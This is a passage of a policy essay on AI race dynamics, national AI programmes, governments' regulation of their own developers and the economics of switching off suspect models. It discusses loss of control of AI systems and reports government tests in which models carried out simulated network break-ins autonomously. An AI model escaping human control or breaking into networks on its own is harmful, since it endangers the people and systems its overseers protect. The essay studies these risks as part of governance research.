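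If everyone's capability is public, the leader divides its lead over the runner-up by e and chooses that level of safety. With e = 0.5, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses complete safety (a level of 1), but one that is only 0.1 ahead chooses a level of 0.2.

Adding teams can lower the risk if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With m = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

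The model assumes that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less.

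One of their historical examples is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production but kept the real numbers secret, and the US Air Force privately concluded that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40.

For AI, this suggests that honest information about capabilities would make a lopsided race safer but could make a close one more dangerous. The race between the United States and China looks more like a close one, as the figures below show.

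### Enmity matters as much as numbers

The result of the race model depends on the assumptions that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, that safety work always slows a team down, and that teams choose once and can't make binding agreements. In practice, some safety work also makes a product better, since customers want AI agents that follow instructions. Armstrong and colleagues note that trust and coordination could let teams move away from the dangerous outcome, and they suggest merging rival groups into joint projects.

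The model also gives every team the same enmity. The number of teams and their enmity enter the formula only as a product, n·e, so halving the enmity lowers the risk as much as halving the number of teams. With m = 1, two bitter rivals (e = 1) face a 50% risk of disaster, while five friendly teams (e = 0.2) face no risk.

A government that merges its AI companies into a single national project could therefore make the race more dangerous, even while reducing the number of competitors. To illustrate with invented values, suppose that three American companies and one Chinese company compete with an enmity of 0.3. The risk is 1 − 1/(4 × 0.3), or 17%. If the American companies merge under government control, only two teams remain, but the contest is now openly between two states. If enmity rises to 0.8, the risk goes up to 38%.

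States may be even more hostile than the model by Armstrong and colleagues allows. It leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might think this way, as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Such officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was to lag behind a rival.

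### More chances of an accident

Even if competition changed nobody's behaviour, more developers would mean more chances of an accident. If each of n developers has a probability p of losing control of its system, and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 2%, two developers give a risk of about 4% and ten give about 18%.

The failures may not be independent, however. If all ten developers adapted the same open-weight model and it had a hidden flaw, they would tend to fail together. The chance that at least one fails would still be 2% if they always failed together, compared with 20% if no two ever did. Sharing a model therefore makes it less likely that any developer has an accident, but an accident that does happen may affect all ten at once.

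This calculation and the race model can reinforce each other. In one version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' race, the loser's precautions also affect the risk of disaster. Each state then takes less care, because its rival's mistakes can undo the benefit of its own precautions. If both states' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.5 and neither state knows its own capability, each chooses three-quarters as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless it would have chosen complete safety anyway.

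Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem, the unilateralist's curse, that can affect even developers who aren't competing. It arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each decides based on their own estimate of whether it would do good. The action happens if any one of them takes it, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate.

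For example, suppose that several developers each have a model whose weights would be dangerous to publish, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging publication to be safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 41% for five developers and 65% for ten, though all of them may mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that each hold back more than it would on its own judgement, for instance by following the majority view.

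National control makes that remedy harder to apply, because it is meant to keep anyone abroad from stopping a country's use of its AI. Each state that acquires its own dangerous model can release it even if everyone else advises against it.

### How far behind are the national programmes?

None of the three arguments accounts for differences in developers' capabilities. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. If ten other countries shared the rest equally, each would have about 1%. Woodward and Rogoyski think a small or middle power can realistically control how it runs and deploys AI, but can't train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

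A programme that far behind makes almost no difference to the race. When capabilities are public, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model responds only to the runner-up. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and e is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and would choose the same if the weakest team dropped out. But if the weakest team improved to 0.95, the leader would cut its safety level to 0.1.

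Developers far behind the leaders also add little to the risk of accidents. If two leading developers each have an independent 2% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 3.96%. Adding eight distant developers, each with a 0.01% chance, raises this to only 4.04%.

Competitors that are far behind might still take risks to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. But *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, suggests that a trailing state with little capability won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Both findings can hold if competitors gamble only when they are close enough to win. In that case, the experiment is more relevant to China than to a country with 1% of the world's computing power.

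Chinese AI developers are close enough behind American ones to matter here. In November 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that American frontier companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Amodei runs one of those companies, but British and American government testers also found a limited gap in July. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the testers tried the Chinese model Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The leading American models completed an average of 28.5 steps, and Kimi K3 completed 17. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so in six or seven.

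In a separate test of 41 recent software weaknesses, the best closed models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on about 20, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. The testers ran the closed models without the safeguards that customers' versions have, in order to measure the models' full ability.

Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model, which weakens the case for ignoring distant countries. A government that could never train such a model can download it, remove its restrictions and give it access to important systems. Even without racing anyone, that government can have an accident with a model that sometimes breaks into a weakly defended network by itself. So more organisations could lose control of a capable agent than can train one, and their number grows whenever a developer publishes better weights.

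Being behind the leading developers also protects a national programme only temporarily if AI becomes difficult to control at a fixed level of capability. As training methods improve, a programme that is three years behind may eventually reach that level. By then the leaders may have learned how to control such systems and shared their methods, or they may already have failed to control them. The trailing programme's safety therefore depends partly on what the leaders publish and whether its own engineers use it.

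### A race between countries or companies?

The contest between the United States and China accounts for only part of the risk, because American companies also compete with one another. Amodei wrote that they are "rarely more than a few months apart", so the leading American company's nearest rival is usually another American company. The leading company would still have a reason to hurry if every Chinese developer stopped.

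Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this commercial race. Each company, or lab, decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Moving faster improves a lab's chance of winning a large commercial prize, but it leaves less time for safety research and so makes a catastrophe that would hit every lab more likely. Gan's calculations cover the period from AI that can automate the engineering work in AI development to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

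Three competing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint profits, they would take 69 months, and the probability would fall to 6%. With two competing labs the probability is 53%, and with four or five it is 81%. In these calculations, the total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are, so the probability rises with more labs only because they choose to move faster.

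Gan calculates how much safety a lab must gain before it accepts another month of delay. A racing lab accepts the delay only if it reduces the hazard, meaning the danger accumulated over the whole period, by at least 0.083. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the prize. The rest arises because each of the three labs considers only a third of the danger its own speed creates.

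The 75% starting probability is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model isn't evidence that catastrophe is that likely. When Gan repeats the analysis with 25%, the common rule reduces the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69, which is still a large benefit. But the model covers only commercial competition within one country, so it can't measure how much China adds to the risk.

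Gan found that if every lab immediately published all its findings about capability, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's position can make a race more dangerous, but in Gan's case the labs share the work itself, so none has a lead to defend. Such publication conflicts directly with national control, because the findings would also reach foreign developers. A government that wants a national advantage would probably forbid it.

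Companies and officials also cite the contest with China as a reason not to slow down. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that there was no real race between the United States and China at the time, and that American companies had used the story of one to attract resources and justify lighter regulation. The same paper reports the first signs that the two governments were becoming interested in such a race, and they may start one if both come to believe it is already under way.

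### Do states have to race?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model for a race between states to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. In this puzzle from game theory, each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. People who think a race between states is inevitable often have this model in mind.

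One argument is that the assumptions used to justify a US race to superintelligence also imply that racing is more dangerous. Those who want the United States to race assume that the first country with a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want above all to survive. But an AI that could defeat any army would also threaten the country that built it if people lost control of it. And it would probably give one country a decisive lead only if it improved extremely quickly, which would leave very little time to develop new methods of control.

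Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint if the other also shows restraint. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table appears to have the last two numbers the wrong way round, but the text makes the intended order clear.) Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is then the better choice if

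10q > 2q + 1(1 − q)

which means that q must be above 1/9, or about 11%. On these numbers, a state should hold back even if it strongly suspects that its rival will race.

This result depends mainly on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. A government that valued supremacy highly and thought it would probably keep control of a superintelligence might put that payoff at 12. It would then race whatever its rival did, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma after all. So the disagreement is largely about how likely people are to keep control, and how much a state would gain if they did.

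Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a cautious state could still decide to race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival would accept the 10% risk. But if inspections could persuade it that the chance of a Chinese project was only 5%, it would hold back. This is why Katzke and Futerman consider verification so important.

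In other models, too, the outcome depends on the size of the danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms race if the danger is low and hold back if it is high. At intermediate levels, either outcome is stable, so a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. The experiment on falling behind has a similar structure when players must develop either safely throughout or unsafely throughout. If an unsafe player has less than about a 52% chance of losing everything, both players choose unsafe development. Above about 92%, both choose safe development, and between those values either outcome is stable.

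The percentages come from the payoffs in that particular game, so they can't be used to estimate the real threshold for AI. But the pattern suggests that evidence about the danger can change the outcome of a race. If two governments came to believe that loss of control was much more likely than they had thought, each might prefer restraint even if its attitude to the other stayed the same.

*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that superpowers will probably race unless they can establish an international system to prevent dangerous development. If AI can provide overwhelming power, the race ends with one country dominating the world, a war to prevent that, or loss of control. Middle powers can't compete in this race or easily stop it, so building their own national models would do little to protect them.

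*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) challenges the idea that racing is inevitable. It models governments choosing between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and varies how much the winner gains over the loser. It finds that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium if losing control would be harmful enough. Both papers can be right, since the more pessimistic one describes what happens without an international agreement and this one describes why countries might want one.

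### What happened when one company slowed down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. It says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Even so, Anthropic slowed down slightly on its own four months later.

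Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

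The AI Futures Project estimates that the 42-day delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that the effect is small because the company's other research continues during the delay, and adds that the estimate is probably slightly too low.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. This could have a larger effect, because AI systems now help to develop better ones. Lifland's group estimates that if developers kept to such a wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

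Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that 60 days would postpone superintelligence by about four months. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland also stresses that his figures are very uncertain.

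A much larger sacrifice by one company would reduce the risk more, but still far less than a common rule would. In Gan's model, when one of three labs cuts its capabilities research almost to nothing, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they devote to such research only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a rule binding all three would bring.

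In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that a company can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices because good researchers want to work where those practices exist. The race models leave out this effect, which may be important. Anthropic had committed to giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September, recommended similar steps. But Gan points out that the accord is voluntary and does not address speed. Companies are more likely to copy a practice that helps them recruit than one that would make them lose their lead.

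Amodei still opposes stopping AI development, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the pause to show China that it is serious about an agreement. If negotiations fail and China is determined to race, he would have the United States resume development, but as slowly as it can without losing.

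Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how much time is needed to reduce the risk. Amodei has argued that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce it, while Lifland thinks that making it very small will take many years. An American lead of 6 to 12 months is too short by either estimate. The United States could use up that lead by slowing all its companies together, but to gain more time without falling behind, it would need China to slow down too.

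## Do governments regulate their own AI developers less strictly?

Governments sometimes regulate their own AI developers less strictly, but the evidence doesn't show that they generally do. In the clearest case, France, Germany and Italy tried to soften European rules in 2023 under pressure from a French and a German developer. Elsewhere, governments have been strict with domestic developers about the dangers that worry them most, such as hacking and political dissent. The Pentagon punished an American developer for insisting on its own limits, so a government can be harsh with a developer and still weaken human control over that developer's AI.

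### The regulator's conflict of interest

A government may fund an AI developer, buy from it and take pride in it as a national champion, meaning a domestic company it supports because the company serves national aims. The same government decides how much testing the developer must do before releasing a model. Any safety rule that slows such a developer also slows progress toward a national aim.

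Suppose a government owns 20% of a developer worth €10 billion and is considering a compulsory three-month safety test. If the delay would cut the developer's value by 5%, the treasury would lose €100 million. Testing a foreign rival would cost the treasury nothing. The loss gives the finance minister a reason to oppose the test, whether or not it would catch a dangerous fault. A defence ministry that has planned its operations around one model has a similar reason, even if the state owns no shares.

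Nuclear regulation has had the same problem. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear energy, and the government replaced the agency with a separate regulator only after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

The American government is taking on several of these roles in AI at once, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* Under an executive order, developers can voluntarily give officials access to new frontier models 30 days before release. The National Security Agency has reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. President Trump has shown interest in government stakes in the leading laboratories, and his administration already holds one in the chip maker Intel. An official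 who found a fault in a new model might therefore delay a tool that colleagues want and lower the value of shares the public owns.

There are also reasons to expect governments to be stricter with their own developers. A government that owns a developer, or is its largest customer, can see more of its work and demand fixes without passing a law. An accident would also embarrass the government as well as the developer. A country with no developer of its own may be lenient with foreign suppliers because it fears they will withhold their products.

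Leniency is also hard to recognise, because safety rules usually cover every company that sells in a market. A government that wants to spare its own developers often has to spare their foreign competitors too. It can weaken a rule for everyone, delay it, exempt certain uses or enforce it loosely, and it may have a legitimate reason for each.

### Europe's AI Act

In late 2023, negotiators were settling the final text of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, including its rules for foundation models, the term they then used for general-purpose models. On 9 November, at a working group of the Council, where national governments negotiate, several countries opposed any regulation of these models. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the European Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. The firm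 says Germany, France and Italy suddenly reversed their position under pressure from national AI companies, especially Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral.

In a joint paper, the three governments proposed codes of conduct instead of prescriptive duties, with no penalties at first, as Euractiv (2023) reported. Signing a code would be voluntary, but the code would bind companies that signed it, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. A critic on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, objected that nobody outside the companies would check whether they kept their promises.

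The governments got only part of what they wanted. The December deal kept binding duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones, such as testing and incident reporting, for the most capable. But it exempted developers of many open-weight models from much of the paperwork, which suited Mistral, and it let companies use a code of practice to show that they comply.

The sovereignty motive is well documented in this case. Both legal accounts name the companies that applied the pressure, and President Macron made the argument himself a few days after the deal. According to the Financial Times, he warned that if Europe regulated faster and harder than its competitors, it would end up regulating things it no longer made or invented. But the joint paper would have relaxed the rules for OpenAI and Google as well as for Mistral.

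Macron returned to the subject at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Frazier writes that French officials put substantial resources into promoting Mistral and attracting capital there, and that Macron courted investors and technology executives with pledges to "simplify" EU rules. Foreign investors were a large part of his audience, so the pledge is better evidence that he wanted companies to build AI in France than that he wanted to shield a French developer from oversight.

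The EU next moved to delay its rules for high-risk systems, the Act's term for AI used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. The rules require providers to keep records and make it possible for people to oversee the systems, so they directly serve human control. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused, but in November it proposed delaying the rules for most high-risk uses by up to 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027.

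The Commission's main stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. That was true, and a regulator with no national champion might have done the same. The Commission also presented the delay as part of a wider effort to cut costs for European business, which shows concern for competitiveness. But the inference that it wanted to protect European AI developers in particular is fairly weak, because the duties for general-purpose models, which matter most to Mistral, had taken effect on schedule in August 2025.

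The Act doesn't apply to AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The official reason is that the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. The exclusion covers American suppliers as well as European ones, so it doesn't favour domestic companies. But it removes European oversight where the state is the customer and its conflict of interest is therefore likely to be strongest. Mistral is active in this market and presents its defence products as serving European sovereignty, while disclaiming responsibility for how customers deploy them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

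### Do national champions have worse safety practices?

If governments protect their champions from safety rules, those companies might have weaker safety practices than other developers. Two recent ratings allow a rough comparison.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its index in July 2026. Seven outside experts examined nine companies using 37 indicators, such as whether independent testers get access to a model before release. Each expert graded the companies in some or all of six areas, and the institute averaged the grades into a score from 0 to 4.3.

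*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covers only developers' published safety frameworks, which explain how the developers will identify and respond to severe risks. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Developer | Home country | Safety practices, July 2026 (0 to 4.3) | Published framework, December 2025 (0 to 100%) |
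|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | 34% |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | 2.01 | 20% |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | 21% |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | 16% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | 0.88 | None published |
| Alibaba | China | 0.87 | None published |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | None published |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | None published |
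| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Not rated | 24% |
| Naver | South Korea | Not rated | 10% |
| Cohere | Canada | Not rated | 8% |

The table appears to support the suspicion. Mistral, the developer with the best-documented political backing in Europe, has the lowest score in the index. The frameworks of G42, Naver and Cohere, which all have close ties to their governments or have sought government support, average 14%, compared with 29% for those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

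But the other six American companies that Stelling and colleagues scored, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, average 17%. Most of the gap is therefore between three leading laboratories and everyone else, wherever they are based. Those three have more money and more safety researchers than Naver or Cohere, and they have had more reason to prepare for severe risks because of the models they build.

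The companies that broke a promise to publish a framework also come from several countries. Sixteen developers made that promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which counts 12 that have published one. Stelling and colleagues list Mistral and Zhipu among those that had not, along with Inflection AI, an American company, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory in Abu Dhabi. G42, also based in Abu Dhabi, did publish a framework, so developers under the same government can behave differently.

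Both ratings have serious weaknesses. SaferAI helped write G42's framework and then gave it the third-highest score. Its scores also measure companies' promises, not whether they keep them. For example, xAI released its model Grok 4 without an accompanying safety document, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

The Future of Life Institute relies mostly on what companies disclose, and four of the nine companies, including Mistral, did not answer its survey. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and so is endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute or ignoring it. Not responding isn't a reliable sign of poor practice either. In 2025, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* asked companies for reports,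 but its researchers had to gather the information themselves for Anthropic as well as for Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

The ratings also grade companies, not the governments that regulate them. The Future of Life Institute describes Mistral's last place as "European dissonance", since the EU is a leader in AI safety regulation. A poor score under strict rules could mean officials are enforcing them leniently against Mistral, but it could equally mean the rules are too new to have changed much, or the company meets its duties without making this public. The American developer xAI failed under a different regulator.

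For human control, the low grades of even the top companies in the index are more worrying than the ranking. On preparation for loss of control, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+, Google DeepMind received a D, and the other six companies failed. Stelling and colleagues found that developers generally offer research directions instead of working safeguards against loss of control. Cohere's framework leaves out the risk of AI acting autonomously or copying itself, on the grounds that research on it is immature.

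### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The prohibition on autonomous warfare preserved human control over AI by keeping a person in the decision to kill. The surveillance prohibition had a different purpose, which was to protect citizens from their own government.

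In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses a court's opinion to reconstruct what happened next. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On 3 March, he formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk". On 6 March, his officials ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

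The Pentagon's position is understandable, because a commander can't rely on a tool if its maker may object to how he uses it, and Americans elect their government but not Anthropic's board. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* describes a dilemma seen by Michael Froman of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. A state is not fully sovereign if private companies can limit its use of a critical technology, but without those limits it may have too much power.

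A contract that permits "any lawful use" leaves the government to set the limits, through laws and the military's own rules. If officials relax those rules, the contract permits whatever the new rules allow, whereas a contract that explicitly forbids autonomous weapons still forbids them.

Anthropic challenged two designations, and the courts disagreed with each other. Weinger (2026) reports in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that Judge Rita Lin struck down one of them in August. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but found that it had illegally punished a critic. She also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

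In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces its own limits does not pose the kind of danger that legally justifies a blacklisting. On the majority's reading, a limit that a developer openly sets for safety can count as a threat to national security.

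In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

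Anthropic could refuse because it was a private company with other customers and access to the courts. If the government had owned it, Hegseth or a colleague could have ordered the company to drop its limits. There would have been no contract to dispute, and the public might never have heard of the disagreement. More national control over a developer can therefore mean less human control over its models, if the developer's limits were stricter than the state's. The Cairo Review predicts that governments will insist more firmly on their own terms as models become indispensable to them.

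But a private developer's limits can be weak too. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, and that all four have weakened promises to pause development. Some cited competitors' behaviour, which suggests that commercial pressure can weaken a company's limits even without government pressure. Anthropic's remaining limits were also narrow. When journalists asked Amodei about the strike on the school in Minab, he said such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

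### Governments that were strict at home

China supports its AI companies with money and computing power, yet it regulates them closely. According to The Cairo Review, it can review their security, require them to register models and guide them informally. Since September 2025 it has also required labels on AI-generated content. The Future of Life Institute says that the safety grades of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect this regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. If so, China's government has made its developers somewhat safer than they would have chosen to be, despite its strong national ambitions.

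Sheehan and Singer found that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding rules. Filtering forbidden opinions gives a company no particular skill at stopping an AI agent. Bureaucratic control could also slow China's best developers or drive away their engineers, so the government has a reason to be strict about speech and more patient about technical risks that would be expensive to fix.

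The American government has been strict with domestic developers over cybersecurity. According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, then had OpenAI limit an early version of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while officials assessed its abilities. Neither step looks like favouritism, but in December 2025 President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and his order called for light national rules to preserve American dominance in AI. This sovereignty motive is as well documented as the French one, and it also applies to safety rules.

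Several states have regulated anyway. California requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own, as Stelling and colleagues note. New York has passed a similar law. Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026).

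The conflict of interest may help explain this difference between Washington and the states. Illinois has no army that wants the latest model and no leading frontier developer to protect, so it has little to lose from a strict rule. California fits this explanation less well because it is home to most of the leading American developers and collects taxes from them. Its governor vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024 but signed the present law a year later. California's interest in the industry's success may have weakened its rules without preventing them.

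South Korea and the Gulf offer weaker counter-evidence. Naver and G42 both published the frameworks they had promised in Seoul, and G42 scored 38% for risk governance, second only to Anthropic. Both companies sell to customers abroad, who may want proof of good practice, so national ambition can sometimes be a reason to adopt safety measures. But we can tell little from published promises about how the Korean or Emirati government would treat a national champion that broke them.

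These cases suggest that governments are strict with domestic developers when a danger threatens something they already value, such as secure networks, political order or the safety of children. They seem more lenient when a rule would mainly slow the developer down and the danger seems distant or uncertain. Many rules meant to prevent loss of control are of the second kind, so the conflict of interest is especially likely to affect them. However, the evidence is only a handful of cases, and nobody has compared how often regulators penalise domestic and foreign developers for the same failing.

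Such a comparison may soon be possible in Europe. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. The French company Mistral and several American companies have signed the code of practice, under which developers of the most capable models must give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework. If Mistral and an American company submit equally poor frameworks, the AI Office will have to decide whether to treat them the same way.

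## When does national capability help people keep control?

National capability helps people keep control of AI mainly by letting them stop a system that misbehaves. A country that can manage without a model is freer to switch it off, and a country that hosts the data centre can order the operator to stop. Capability may also give a country some say in how foreign developers build their systems, though this is harder. Owning chips or a model does not guarantee any of these benefits.

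### A model that people can afford to switch off

An off switch is of little use to a hospital that can't treat patients without the AI. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and urges organisations to plan for one. Turning off a suspect model makes sense if

p × H > D

where p is the chance that the model is faulty, H is the harm a faulty model would do while staff investigate, and D is the cost of doing without it for that time.

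Suppose a regional health service uses an AI model to schedule operations and order drugs. Staff notice some strange orders and need five days to find out whether the model is to blame. A faulty model would do €20 million of harm in that time (all figures here are invented). If the service has no substitute, switching the model off would cost €3 million a day in cancelled operations and overtime, or €15 million in total. The director should therefore switch it off only if she thinks the chance that it is faulty is above 75%. If she puts the chance at 60%, she will leave it running.

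Now suppose the service keeps a simpler model in reserve, and its staff practise using it. Switching to it costs €400,000 a day, or €2 million in total, which lowers the threshold to 10%. At p = 60%, the reserve saves €10 million, because the director pays €2 million instead of accepting an expected loss of €12 million. If the reserve costs €3 million a year to maintain, it pays for itself if such a scare happens at least once every three years or so.

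The reserve would also save €78 million if a foreign government cut off the main model for 30 days, provided the same government couldn't cut off the reserve. A budget for national control can therefore also pay for human control.

But a reserve with the same flaw gives no protection. Let s be the chance that the reserve shares the main model's flaw, if the main model has one. Switching over then prevents only part of the expected harm, and it is worthwhile if

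p > D / ((1 − s) × H)

If s is 50%, the threshold rises from 10% to 20%. If s is 90%, it rises to 100%, so the director would have to be certain that the main model was faulty. She could instead turn off both models and go back to paper, but that would bring back the €15 million cost and the 75% threshold.

Most national models are adapted from someone else's weights, so they are especially likely to share flaws with other models. A ministry could buy one model from a foreign supplier and another from a domestic one, then find that both were built from the same weights. Buyers should therefore ask where each model's weights and training data came from. Staff who can still do the work by hand are a good backup because they are unlikely to make the same mistakes as the model.

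The reserve can be less capable than the main model if the task allows it. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance distinguishes uses for which "good enough" AI will do from those that need a frontier model, and finds that countries often haven't decided which uses are which. A modest domestic model could probably schedule operations, but finding flaws in the hospital's software before attackers do may require a frontier model. The Stanford program also finds that many national projects lack clear funding and technical expertise, so some countries may officially have a reserve that nobody could run in an emergency.

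### Shutting down a data centre at home

A state has legal authority over the data centres on its soil, including those that foreign companies own. In Britain, *Alex Sobel's amendment*, published by the UK Parliament, would let ministers use that authority in an emergency. Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding it to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would allow regulations under which a minister could order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network, and that this could have catastrophic results, such as large-scale disruption to essential services.

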